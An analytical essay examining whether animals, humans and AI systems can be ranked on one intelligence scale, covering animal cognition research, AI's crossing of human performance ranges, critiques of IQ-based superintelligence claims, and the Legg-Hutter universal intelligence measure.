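People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a statistic called the general factor. If animals also had a general factor, and species differed mainly in how much of it they had, that would be evidence that species can be ranked on one scale.

Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) gathered 555 correlations between mental abilities in non-human animals. A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated, and 1 means one predicts the other perfectly. The average was 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. The researchers called this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

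Animals seem to have a general factor, but it leaves most of the differences between individuals unexplained. If every pair among *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the best summary score captures a share (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of those differences. For ten tests and a correlation of 0.185, that is 27 per cent. Ten unrelated tests would give 10 per cent, because even then a summary can capture one test's worth of variation. In people, the best summary score commonly captures 40 per cent or more.

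Kurzgesagt, which makes animated science videos, cites this result in the source notes to a film about AI, under the statement "Humans have general intelligence, while animals do not". The result does not support so sharp a division, because the whole confidence interval is above zero. The statement also mixes two meanings of "general". Kurzgesagt means a mind that can work on any sort of problem, whereas Poirier and colleagues measured whether animals that do well on one test also do well on others. A species could do badly on most problems and still have a strong general factor, if its best members did slightly better than the rest on all of them.

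General factors of this kind also compare individuals within a species, while the staircase compares species. People who run 100 metres fastest tend to be fast over 200 metres too, and the same is presumably true of horses, but we can't tell from either correlation whether people or horses are faster. Evidence for the staircase would have to show that species that are better at one ability tend to be better at the others.

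Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson looked for a single ranking of non-human primates in a 2006 meta-analysis. They pooled nine kinds of published experiment, including detour problems, pulling the right string to get food, and unlearning a rule when the experimenter reverses it. Their statistical model allowed each genus an overall ability as well as strengths on particular kinds of test. Some genera did consistently better than others, with the great apes in front, and the strengths on particular tests added little. A second meta-analysis in 2007 linked the overall ability to brain size.

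This is good evidence for a common dimension, and Pinker's gadget account does not obviously predict it. But the evidence covers only one branch of the evolutionary tree and leaves out humans, chickens and ants. The experiments also tested almost entirely objects and rules, where the chimpanzees did about as well as the children in Herrmann's study. If they had included social tasks, the differences might have been harder to fit on one scale.

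Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017). They judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but warned that a statistical factor needs further tests before anyone can treat it as a real general ability, especially in primates. In a commentary published with the article, the cognitive scientist Franck Ramus argued that a general factor can emerge when many causes each affect several abilities. Poor nutrition, for instance, could impair both an animal's memory and its attention. A mind made entirely of gadgets could therefore produce a general factor, so finding one would not refute Pinker.

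Other researchers expect abilities to evolve separately. Juliane Bräuer and colleagues (2020), whom Kurzgesagt also quotes, argue that there is no "one cognition". Dogs are outstanding at reading human gestures but ordinary at physical problems. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools, yet they do no better than related birds on other physical tasks. Bräuer and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular demands on each species. Their explanation fits the dogs and crows better than a single dimension does, but a single dimension fits Deaner's primates better. One scale may be able to rank species that live in similar ways but not more distant ones.

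### When an animal fails a test

In all these comparisons, an animal can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. A fish may not see the display well, and a well-fed rat may not care about the reward. In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence at all. He thought that differences in testing conditions could explain the differences in their scores, that all of them learn by associating events, and that humans differ from other vertebrates because only humans have a mechanism for language.

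Macphail proposed that chickens and chimpanzees belong on the same step, with humans above them. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) reports that most of the experts who commented on his proposal rejected it, and that one pair called it an epitaph for their field. The proposal is extreme, but it is hard to refute completely, because a critic who shows that pigeons fail at something monkeys can do must also show that no fairer test would have let the pigeons succeed.

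In 1980, Thomas tried to avoid the problem. He thought it might be impossible to validly compare how fast or how accurately different species learn, so he listed eight kinds of learning, in order, and asked which of them an animal could manage at all. In *Comparisons of Animal “Smart” Using The First Four Stages* (2020), Shah, Commons and Harrigan rank tasks by complexity and assign an animal a stage based on the tasks it performs successfully.

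Both methods rank tasks clearly, but ranking animals with them is harder. An animal may pass a difficult task in one area and fail an easy one in another, and the researcher then has to choose which result counts. A failure is also ambiguous, because the animal might have succeeded with a different apparatus. Shah and colleagues call their scale ordinal, meaning that it gives an order but not the distances between ranks, so it could not support the room premise even where it works.

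### A break in kind, or more of the same

Macphail put the main divide between humans and all other animals. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli did the same in *Darwin's mistake* (2008), but for a different reason. They rejected Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. They argued that only humans can reason systematically about relations between relations, and that neither language nor culture is enough to explain this ability.

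In one kind of experiment, an animal sees two circles and must choose between two squares and a triangle with a star. The squares are correct because, like the circles, they are the same as each other. Some animals learn to choose correctly, which seems to show that they understand sameness. Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could succeed without any idea of "same", by noticing how much variety each pair contains and choosing the one with as little as the circles. They explain other apparent successes in a similar way. The weakness of this strategy is that a simpler explanation is nearly always available, and sometimes it would explain human behaviour as well.

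Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi defended the continuity of human and animal intelligence in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They argue that humans can process more information than other animals and share it more widely between memory, attention and learning. They think the evidence for special human faculties often reflects this general difference. For example, a child may do better than an ape at a social task because the task requires keeping track of more things, whether or not the child has a special social skill.

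Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that people can do things no animal can. A mind that can hold only two things at once cannot grasp a rule that relates four, so a steady increase in capacity can produce abilities that look entirely new. The two sides could therefore agree about what chimpanzees fail to do and still disagree about why. Nobody can test this by giving an ape much more capacity, but Penn and colleagues would expect such an ape to go on failing, while Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect it to begin to succeed.

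Herrmann's results fit poorly with the capacity theory, because children with more general capacity than chimpanzees should have outperformed them on the physical tasks as well as the social ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that a two-year-old's capacity is still growing, or that the physical tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. But if the children's capacity was still growing, their large lead on the social tasks is harder to explain. Capacity probably accounts for much of what adult humans can do that other animals can't, but something about how human children attend to other people also seems necessary.

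The capacity theory gives the ranking premise its best chance of being true, since it names one quantity that might underlie the whole staircase. But if Penn and colleagues are right, human intelligence is not a larger amount of what chimpanzees have, and a scale that ranks other animals does not extend to humans.

### Ants, chickens, chimpanzees and humans

Adult humans clearly outperform chimpanzees on most abilities, including language, mathematics, planning and learning from others. The possible exceptions are narrow, such as recalling eight numerals after a glance. Such a consistent lead would be surprising if abilities varied independently. If each species had an even chance of leading on each of ten unrelated abilities, one species would lead on all ten in only 1 of 512 cases. The human lead therefore probably has a common cause, perhaps capacity, culture or a new way of reasoning.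 However, humans chose which abilities to compare, and that choice may have favored them.

Chimpanzees probably rank above chickens, but this is less certain. Most specialists rejected Macphail's claim that vertebrates are equal in intelligence, and great apes ranked above other primates in studies that compared them. But those studies included no birds, and the crows show that being a bird is a poor predictor of what a species can do.

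Ants are the hardest to place on a single scale. According to the biologist Antoine Wystrach, whom Kurzgesagt quotes, ants find their way by the sun, polarised light, smells, wind, slope and a count of their own steps, and probably use more kinds of cue than people do. They seem to have separate modules for these tasks and no single map that combines them. An ant would lose to a chicken or a chimpanzee on most tests of flexible problem solving, if there were versions all three could take, but it might beat a person at unaided navigation. One could still put the ant on the bottom step by arguing that this kind of navigation isn't intelligence, but then the ranking depends partly on a decision about what to count.

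The data therefore support a partial ranking. Humans rank above chimpanzees, chickens and ants on nearly everything researchers have tested, and chimpanzees probably rank above chickens. Ants rank below the other three in flexibility, but not in every skill. This ranking doesn't measure how far apart the animals are.

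## How far apart the steps are

The room premise is that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is small compared with the range open to machines above us. A ranking of intelligences can't support this premise, because it doesn't give the distances between them. *How Smart Are Humans?*, an essay that disputes the premise, first sets out the usual argument for it. People can build computers and send things into space and animals can't, so the range of possible intelligence must be very wide, and it would be surprising if humans were at the top. This argument starts from a huge gap between humans and animals, whereas Urban calls the same gap tiny. Both descriptions could be right, since the gap could be huge compared with the differences among animals and tiny compared with whatever lies above us. But the argument shows only that the range is at least as wide as the gap between animals and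 humans, and that there is probably something above us, so humans could still be nine tenths of the way up.

### Yudkowsky's line

Yudkowsky drew a rival picture in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that people deal socially only with other people, so the scale of intelligence seems to them to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own line has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near its left end, with the last two almost touching, and extends far to the right.

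Yudkowsky measures the distances in "the space of brain designs". The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by minor genetic tweaks. He thinks a chimpanzee's brain design is much further from both. But a chimpanzee has all three parts too, so having them does not distinguish it from people. He would need a measure of how differently the parts are built and connected, which he does not offer.

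The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was astonished, because he reserved that end of the line for minds such as planet-sized computers. Most of his examples come from science fiction, and he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

In the same essay, he gives a better argument that there is room for intelligence above ours. Human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and people have improvised ways to use them for physics. Even with trillions of connections in the brain, a person has to concentrate fully to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. A brain that finds arithmetic so hard is unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible in science. The argument is weaker for abilities that the brain did evolve for, such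 as persuading other people.

### Fifty years of chess

If the human range is as narrow as Yudkowsky draws it, a steadily improving machine should pass quickly from the worst human performance to the best. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, looked at how long this had taken. The group's *The range of human intelligence* collects several cases, and later pages from the group date some of them more carefully.

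| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | 42 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| Sorting images by content | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

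Chess gives the clearest figures because the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the score when they meet. A 400-point lead means about ten points won for every one lost anywhere on the scale, so Elo is an interval scale for chess. A beginner has about 800 points, and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program from 1957 played at about 800, and Rybka became the first to overtake the top human rating in 2006, 49 years later. The 1957 date is uncertain because it comes from a graph that gives no sources. Another unsourced graph puts a machine above 1000 as early as 1950, which would mean that machines took even longer to cross the human range.

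AI Impacts lists the images alongside the games, but they are an exception to the slow pattern. Most of the slow crossings of the human range are in board games, which may be unusual. Even so, the record is hard to reconcile with a scale that puts the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains why similar brains can perform differently. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The slow ones have broken parts, such as a leaking fuel tank, that a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. But someone building a first car from scratch shouldn't expect it to go hundreds of miles an hour soon after it reaches two. Similarly, harmful mutations might account for much of the difference in mental ability between people. A genius would then have a less damaged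 copy of the design everyone shares, and AI developers who had matched the performance of a badly damaged copy might still have most of the design work left to do.

Grace says that mutations would make people vary in intelligence whether or not intelligence was hard to improve, so we can learn little from the variation about how hard it is to improve. This means we can't infer fast progress from brain similarity, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow.

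### Mice, chimpanzees and brain size

The blogger Scott Alexander at first found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and used Go as an example. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol. Grace's longer record made Alexander doubt the argument, and he tried to reconcile the two in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017).

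One of Alexander's suggestions is that chess makes poor use of the human brain. The brain does difficult calculations to catch a ball, yet most people cannot multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Playing chess may be like having a powerful computer that runs only one video game, and having to do arithmetic by building a calculator out of blocks inside the game. Masters would then use much more of their brain's power than bad players, who would use very little, so chess ability would vary widely even if brains were nearly equal. Alexander offers driving as a counterexample. Brains are meant for moving among objects, but self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

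He also considers that a machine might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average performance falls in the human range. He finds it surprising that the average would fall in that range so often.

Alexander thinks the explanation that best fits the data is that Hofstadter was right. He invents a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, humans are so far above other animals that there is room for large differences among people. A program that started at zero and gained four points a year would reach the chimpanzee in five years and need another 45 to reach Einstein. Because he made up the numbers, they show only that the idea is coherent.

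For real numbers he turns to the encephalization quotient (EQ), which divides an animal's brain size by the size expected for its body. He gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Whether the gap below chimpanzees or the gap above them is larger depends on how one compares the figures:

| Comparison | Mouse to chimpanzee | Chimpanzee to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 2.5 ÷ 0.5 = 5 | 7.5 ÷ 2.5 = 3 |
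| Difference | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 | 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 |

By the ratio of their EQs, mice and chimpanzees are further apart than chimpanzees and humans, as on Yudkowsky's line. But by difference, the chimpanzee-human gap is two and a half times the mouse-chimpanzee gap. Alexander doesn't know which to use. Both calculations are correct for brain size. To choose between them, we would have to know how intelligence rises with EQ, for instance whether doubling EQ always adds the same amount of intelligence. That would require a separate measure of intelligence with known distances, which would make EQ unnecessary.

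EQ is also an imperfect guide to the order. One of Alexander's readers puts dolphins at about 4, well above chimpanzees, but few people would rank dolphins higher on that evidence alone. EQ also can't be used to test the room premise, because a computer has no body from which to calculate an expected brain size.

Alexander also compares raw brain volumes. They ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, and chimpanzees have 275 to 500. He says the largest and smallest human brains differ by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. By his figures, the human range spans 450 cubic centimetres and the gap to a chimpanzee is 550 to 775, so the gap is somewhat larger. The human range is still far too wide to show as two points that nearly touch. But brain volume only weakly predicts intelligence among people, so a wide range in volume is weak evidence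 of a wide range in ability.

### Faster crossings since 2023

Recent AI systems have crossed parts of the human range much faster than chess programs did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed cases of AI passing human experts, giving more weight to those with outside graders or new questions. When researchers built GPQA in late 2023, experts with PhDs in the relevant fields scored 65 per cent on its graduate-level science questions, and the best model scored 39 per cent. Models passed the experts within about a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on the hardest part of GPQA.

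AI systems improved at a similar pace in mathematics contests. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result. But experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took days. A year later, another of the company's systems scored 35, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. In the cases Margondai and colleagues reviewed, AI systems repeatedly went from well below expert level to matching or surpassing experts in one to two years.

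These crossings started higher in the human range than the one in chess. GPQA's experts are near the top of that range, so the model that scored 39 per cent had less far to go than a beginner at chess. Test designers also tend to write questions that are slightly too hard for current models, and models are likely to answer such questions correctly soon. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that models now reach the ceiling within months on tests meant to last for years.

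The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab covered more of the human range by placing groups of people on an index of AI capability built from many technical and scientific tests. Average people scored 0.55, experts in a field 2.54, and top performers 4.53, so the two gaps are equal at 1.99 points each. AI systems passed average people in late 2022 and experts in 2025. When GPT-5 was the strongest model in its data, the lab forecast that AI systems would reach the level of top performers in October 2027, about five years after passing average people.

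The top of this scale is uncertain because it depends on two scores, one from a mathematics medallist and one from a leading player on a geography test. The lab also had to leave out tests that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, because including them placed average people above experts.

The time AI takes to cross a range of ability depends on both how wide the range is and how fast AI is improving. Developers in the 2020s have had vastly more money and computing power than the chess programmers of the 1960s, so a range crossed in five years might be as wide as the one that took 49 years in chess.

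Comparing two stretches of progress within one field avoids some of this problem. Chess programs reached beginner level almost as soon as they could play, then took 49 years to pass the best human, which fits Hofstadter's view. On general technical questions, AI research took nearly seventy years to match average people and may need about five more to match the best, which fits Yudkowsky's. But progress sped up over those seventy years, so the second comparison makes the human range look narrower than it is. In some areas, AI has hardly begun to cross that range. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks.

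### An IQ of 12,952

Urban sometimes gives the distance above us as a number. Kottke quotes Urban's story of an AI that reaches a four-year-old's understanding of the world. Within an hour it has unified general relativity and quantum mechanics, and ninety minutes later it is "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". Urban adds that we call an IQ of 130 smart and one of 85 stupid, but have no word for an IQ of 12,952.

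An IQ score states where someone ranks among other people. Test makers set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. Someone with 130 is two standard deviations above the average and has outscored about 98 per cent of people. For Urban's figure the calculation is

(12,952 − 100) ÷ 15 ≈ 857 standard deviations.

If scores follow the usual bell curve, the top person among eight billion would be a little over six standard deviations above average, with an IQ of about 195. A higher score would not outrank anyone else. The curve puts the odds of a score 857 standard deviations above average at one in a number about 159,000 digits long. No test could produce such a score, and nobody has said what a mind with that score could do.

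Alexander reports a smaller figure from the physicist Stephen Hsu, who calculated that genetic engineering, taken to its limit, could create people a hundred standard deviations above average. Alexander turns this into an IQ of "1000 or so", although a hundred standard deviations of 15 points would make 1,600. Hsu's figure at least has a definite basis, the summed effects of many genes. But those effects were estimated from people within the ordinary range, and they may not keep adding up so far outside it.

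Another problem with "170,000 times" is that a ratio requires a zero point, which IQ lacks. Suppose two people score 100 and 150. If the test makers had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same people would score 500 and about 833. The ratio between their scores would rise from 1.5 to nearly 1.7 with no change in their intelligence. Urban's two numbers are also inconsistent, since 170,000 times the average IQ is 17 million, while 12,952 is only about 130 times the average.

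Urban's multiple, like Son's, has no unit. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the related point that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless levels of intelligence have a single ordering.

### Waiting for experiments

Luke Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very capable AI safe. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), he agreed with most of what Urban wrote but objected to the ninety minutes. Much knowledge comes from interacting with the world, he pointed out, and that sometimes means waiting for a slow natural process. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience even a one-second experiment as lasting more than eleven days.

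AI research has similar delays. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), machine-learning researchers often wait days for experiments to finish. If each improvement to a machine depends on such an experiment, and each experiment depends on the result of the last, ninety minutes is too short for even one improvement.

Yudkowsky would reply that people waste most of the evidence they already have, so a better mind would need fewer experiments. He illustrates this with a fictional computer that starts from "I think, therefore I am" and deduces the existence of rice pudding before anyone connects it to any data. The example is exaggerated, but existing records surely contain discoveries that nobody has made. How many is unknown, and some questions can't be answered from those records. If two theories predict the same results for every experiment so far, even the cleverest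 physicist has to run a new experiment to choose between them. Muehlhauser's point therefore limits how fast a machine could climb, but not how high it could get if it had years instead of minutes.

### Individual brains and accumulated knowledge

People judge the gap between chimpanzees and humans largely by what humans have built. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans could build these things mainly because groups accumulate knowledge over many generations, and much less because of individual brainpower. As part of his evidence, he describes European explorers who starved, or fell ill from food they had prepared wrongly, in places where local people lived well. The explorers had ordinary human brains, but they had not learned the local methods and could not invent them in time.

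A simple model shows how a small difference between minds could produce a large gap in achievement. Suppose each generation keeps a share *r* of what the previous one knew and discovers an amount *a* of its own. Knowledge levels off at *a*/(1 − *r*), where each generation loses as much as it discovers. A species that passes on half its knowledge levels off at 2*a*, while one that passes on 99 per cent levels off at 100*a*, fifty times as much, although its members are no more inventive. If a species loses nothing, *r* is 1 and knowledge grows by *a* each generation without limit.

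*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) applies a similar argument to machines. It attributes the human advantage mainly to symbolic language and cumulative technology, and partly to a brain about three times larger. It calls the result "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". In the model, a species can remove the ceiling on its knowledge only once. Humans have writing and libraries, so a machine could not beat us by the same margin just by forgetting less. It would have to discover more, and doubling *a* only doubles the rate at which knowledge grows.

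This partly supports Urban, because it implies that chimpanzee and human brains are more alike than cities and rockets suggest. But it also removes his reason to expect another small step to produce another large gap in achievement. If a slightly better brain led to skyscrapers only because it let people start accumulating knowledge, a brain slightly better than ours might produce only slightly better work.

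Even if the culture argument is right, machines could collectively come to know far more than humans without any one of them being much cleverer than a person. A million copies of one program could share each discovery at once and make the next within the hour, which would mean a much larger *a* and far shorter generations. Brains also matter in this account, since a chimpanzee raised in a human family does not learn what the children do. But if the argument is right, the size of the difference between a forest nest and a skyscraper does not measure the difference between their builders' brains.

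### Room above the best human players

The most direct evidence of how much room there is above human ability comes from machines that passed the best humans and kept improving. The top rating for a chess program rose from Rybka's 2902 in 2006 to 3558 by July 2020. That is 676 points above Carlsen's record, which is 2,082 points above a beginner's rating. The comparison is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, but it suggests that the gap between the best program and the best human was by then about a third as wide as the gap between the best human and a beginner.

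Go also left room for play better than that of the best humans. AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100 (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

Checkers turned out differently, as researchers proved in 2007 that neither side can force a win if both play perfectly. No machine, however intelligent, could do better than draw against perfect play. How far a machine could surpass the best humans therefore depends on the task. It is also much harder to measure in science or politics, where nobody has worked out perfect play and there are no ratings like those in chess.

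Even in chess, the figures cover only part of the comparison in the room premise. They measure the gaps between human beginners and the best human and between the best human and the best machine, but chimpanzees don't play chess, so there is no chimpanzee-human gap to compare them with.

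## Whether machines fit on the same scale

Chess players and chess programs can be rated on the same scale because they play the same game, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. There is no agreed contest for measuring intelligence as a whole. Several critics conclude that nobody can rank machines against people on a single scale, let alone against chimpanzees and ants.

### Critics of the single scale

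In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for Wired, Kelly (2017) calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He sees a mind as a mixture of many kinds of thinking, as a symphony is a mixture of instruments. He thinks people mistakenly picture intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising, like loudness in decibels. A squirrel remembers for years where it left several thousand acorns, and a calculator does arithmetic better than anyone, but neither ranks above humans in overall intelligence. Kelly expects machines to surpass us in many dimensions, but he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

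Kelly predicts that no single machine will beat humans on every dimension of intelligence. That doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions, since one mind could lead on all of them. Kelly supports the prediction with an engineering rule that nobody can optimise everything at once. Industrial machines together beat the human body at running, lifting and cutting, yet after two centuries no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. The rule is weaker for software, because a computer can hold many specialised programs and run each when needed, and adding one doesn't make the others worse.

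*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) is a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Bostrom's equations for how a machine's intelligence might grow treat intelligence as a single quantity. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought Bostrom's case for a quick jump from human to superhuman intelligence depended on it. Davis wrote that we can measure a brain's size or a computer's speed, but we have no useful measure of intelligence across animals to compare them with. He also asked whether a superintelligence might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, since an elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice.

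The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which points out that Bostrom had called the single dimension inessential. It then gives a version of Bostrom's argument, taken from the philosopher David Chalmers, that hardly mentions intelligence. If people build a system that programs better than they do, that system can build a still better programmer. If programming ability correlates with other reasoning abilities, those will rise too.

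This version doesn't require a scale for all minds, but it assumes that getting better at programming also improves the other abilities. Otherwise, the result would be a superb programmer with an ordinary grasp of physics and people. MIRI lists this as an open question. It expects advanced AI to specialise in some areas and neglect others, and sees no obvious reason why a single number should describe such a system as well as the general factor describes people. It also quotes Bostrom, who says of a future machine with an IQ of 6,455 that "we would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do," and the same is true of Urban's figure of 12,952.

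In *AI as Normal Technology* (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery" concepts. They replace them with capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how much it can change the world around it. A very capable system may have little power if nobody gives it money, equipment or permission to act. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

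Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains confuses it with power, because the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin got his way because millions of people carried out his orders. Writers make the same mistake with the staircase when they use human control over chimpanzees as evidence of how far above them we are. That control is power, and part of it comes from our numbers, weapons and institutions rather than from any individual mind.

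### Model X and Model Y

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make the most detailed case against a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. To measure it with one number, a researcher would have to sort all possible goals and environments into types, decide how much each type counts, and combine a system's results.

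Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no way of combining a system's abilities into a single intelligence score is uniquely correct. If one model gives a system a score of 3.56, they say, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different score. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, but it's unclear whether it should count toward the same total as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving it out would ignore much of what human brains do, while including it would lower the rank of a chatbot that writes well but sees badly.

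Human abilities seem a natural standard partly because humans choose the tests. People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would achieve very little in the deep sea. They would seem unintelligent if judged by the tasks dolphins perform. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider the objection that any system that improves from below human level to above it must pass through human level, just as a climber must pass the three-quarter mark to reach a summit. They answer that intelligence, unlike a mountain, has no well-defined summit.

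Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human minds "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", meaning that it combines abilities and failings in ways we don't expect. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program completely mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people are stupid. The errors therefore don't show that the program is far below us, as someone who believed in one scale might conclude. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine can do much besides IQ tests.

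Their argument is strongest when each of two minds has large advantages over the other, because the weights then decide which one ranks higher. The weights matter much less when one mind leads on almost every ability, so many rankings may be clear even if no single weighting is correct. Suppose A beats B on 95 abilities out of 100 and loses on the other five, always by the same margin. B ranks higher only if the average weight of those five is more than 19 times the average weight of the other 95. Someone could choose such weights, but would need a good reason.

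### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

One way to avoid choosing between tests is to include them all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote a formula for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |
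| π | The agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, a rule for how likely each observation and reward is after each action |
| E | All environments that a computer could work out and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
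| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |

An environment can be any game or task that gives rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a player who always says "one" wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a player who notices the bias does better.

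There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58. A test that favours simple environments rewards agents that guess this way.

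The weights produce some sensible results. Deep Blue scores very low because it plays chess superbly but can do nothing else. A crude program that only records which actions have led to rewards would rank above Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

But the weights are also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula, since even if we should prefer simple explanations, that does not make simple tasks more important than complicated ones. The weights also fall steeply, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that need 100 bits or fewer, though almost all environments need more. Nobody can calculate the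 exact score, because no program can find K for every environment.

### The choice of reference machine

A more serious difficulty is that K depends on the choice of computer, since a task that needs a long program on one machine may need only a short one on another. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of this computer, which they call the reference machine, to matter little. One universal machine can simulate another by using a translation program, so switching machines changes every K by at most the length of that program, which they thought would be small for reasonable machines.

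A small change in K can still change the weight a lot, because K is an exponent. In a hypothetical example with two environments, agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

| Reference machine | Bits for environment 1 | Bits for environment 2 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 2 | 6 | 0.227 | 0.039 |
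| Second machine | 6 | 2 | 0.039 | 0.227 |

The two machines disagree by only four bits about each environment, but they rank the agents in opposite orders.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem has no limit. Hutter had helped devise the measure. The paper begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine but that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience, weights each by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

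Suppose AIXI's first action is to turn left. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which turning left first brings no reward ever, and any other first action brings the maximum reward for ever. They choose a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. The old AIXI scores at most 0.001 on this machine, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They can make the gap as close to 1 as they like by giving the environment more weight.

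They can also rig the measure in favour of any agent that a computer could run, by choosing a new machine that puts most of the weight on an environment that punishes every departure from what that agent would do. On a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing can score as close to the top as they like. The change of machine is small by the usual standard, since the new machine can imitate the old one with about ten extra bits and still bring the agent to within roughly a thousandth of the top score.

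Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and one could object that no sensible person would use them, but nobody has found a way to define a natural machine. One researcher looked for a fair average over all machines, based on how easily each can imitate the others, and proved that none exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that some standard machine can easily imitate, but then someone has to choose the standard.

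This supports a point that Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue informally. The most ambitious attempt to include every task still needed weights, which depended on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Ordinary reference machines might well all rank a learning program above one that acts at random. They are less likely to produce the same ranking of minds with different strengths, and Legg and Hutter admit that even on a fixed machine it is usually hard to prove which of two complex agents scores higher.

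### What AI test scores have in common

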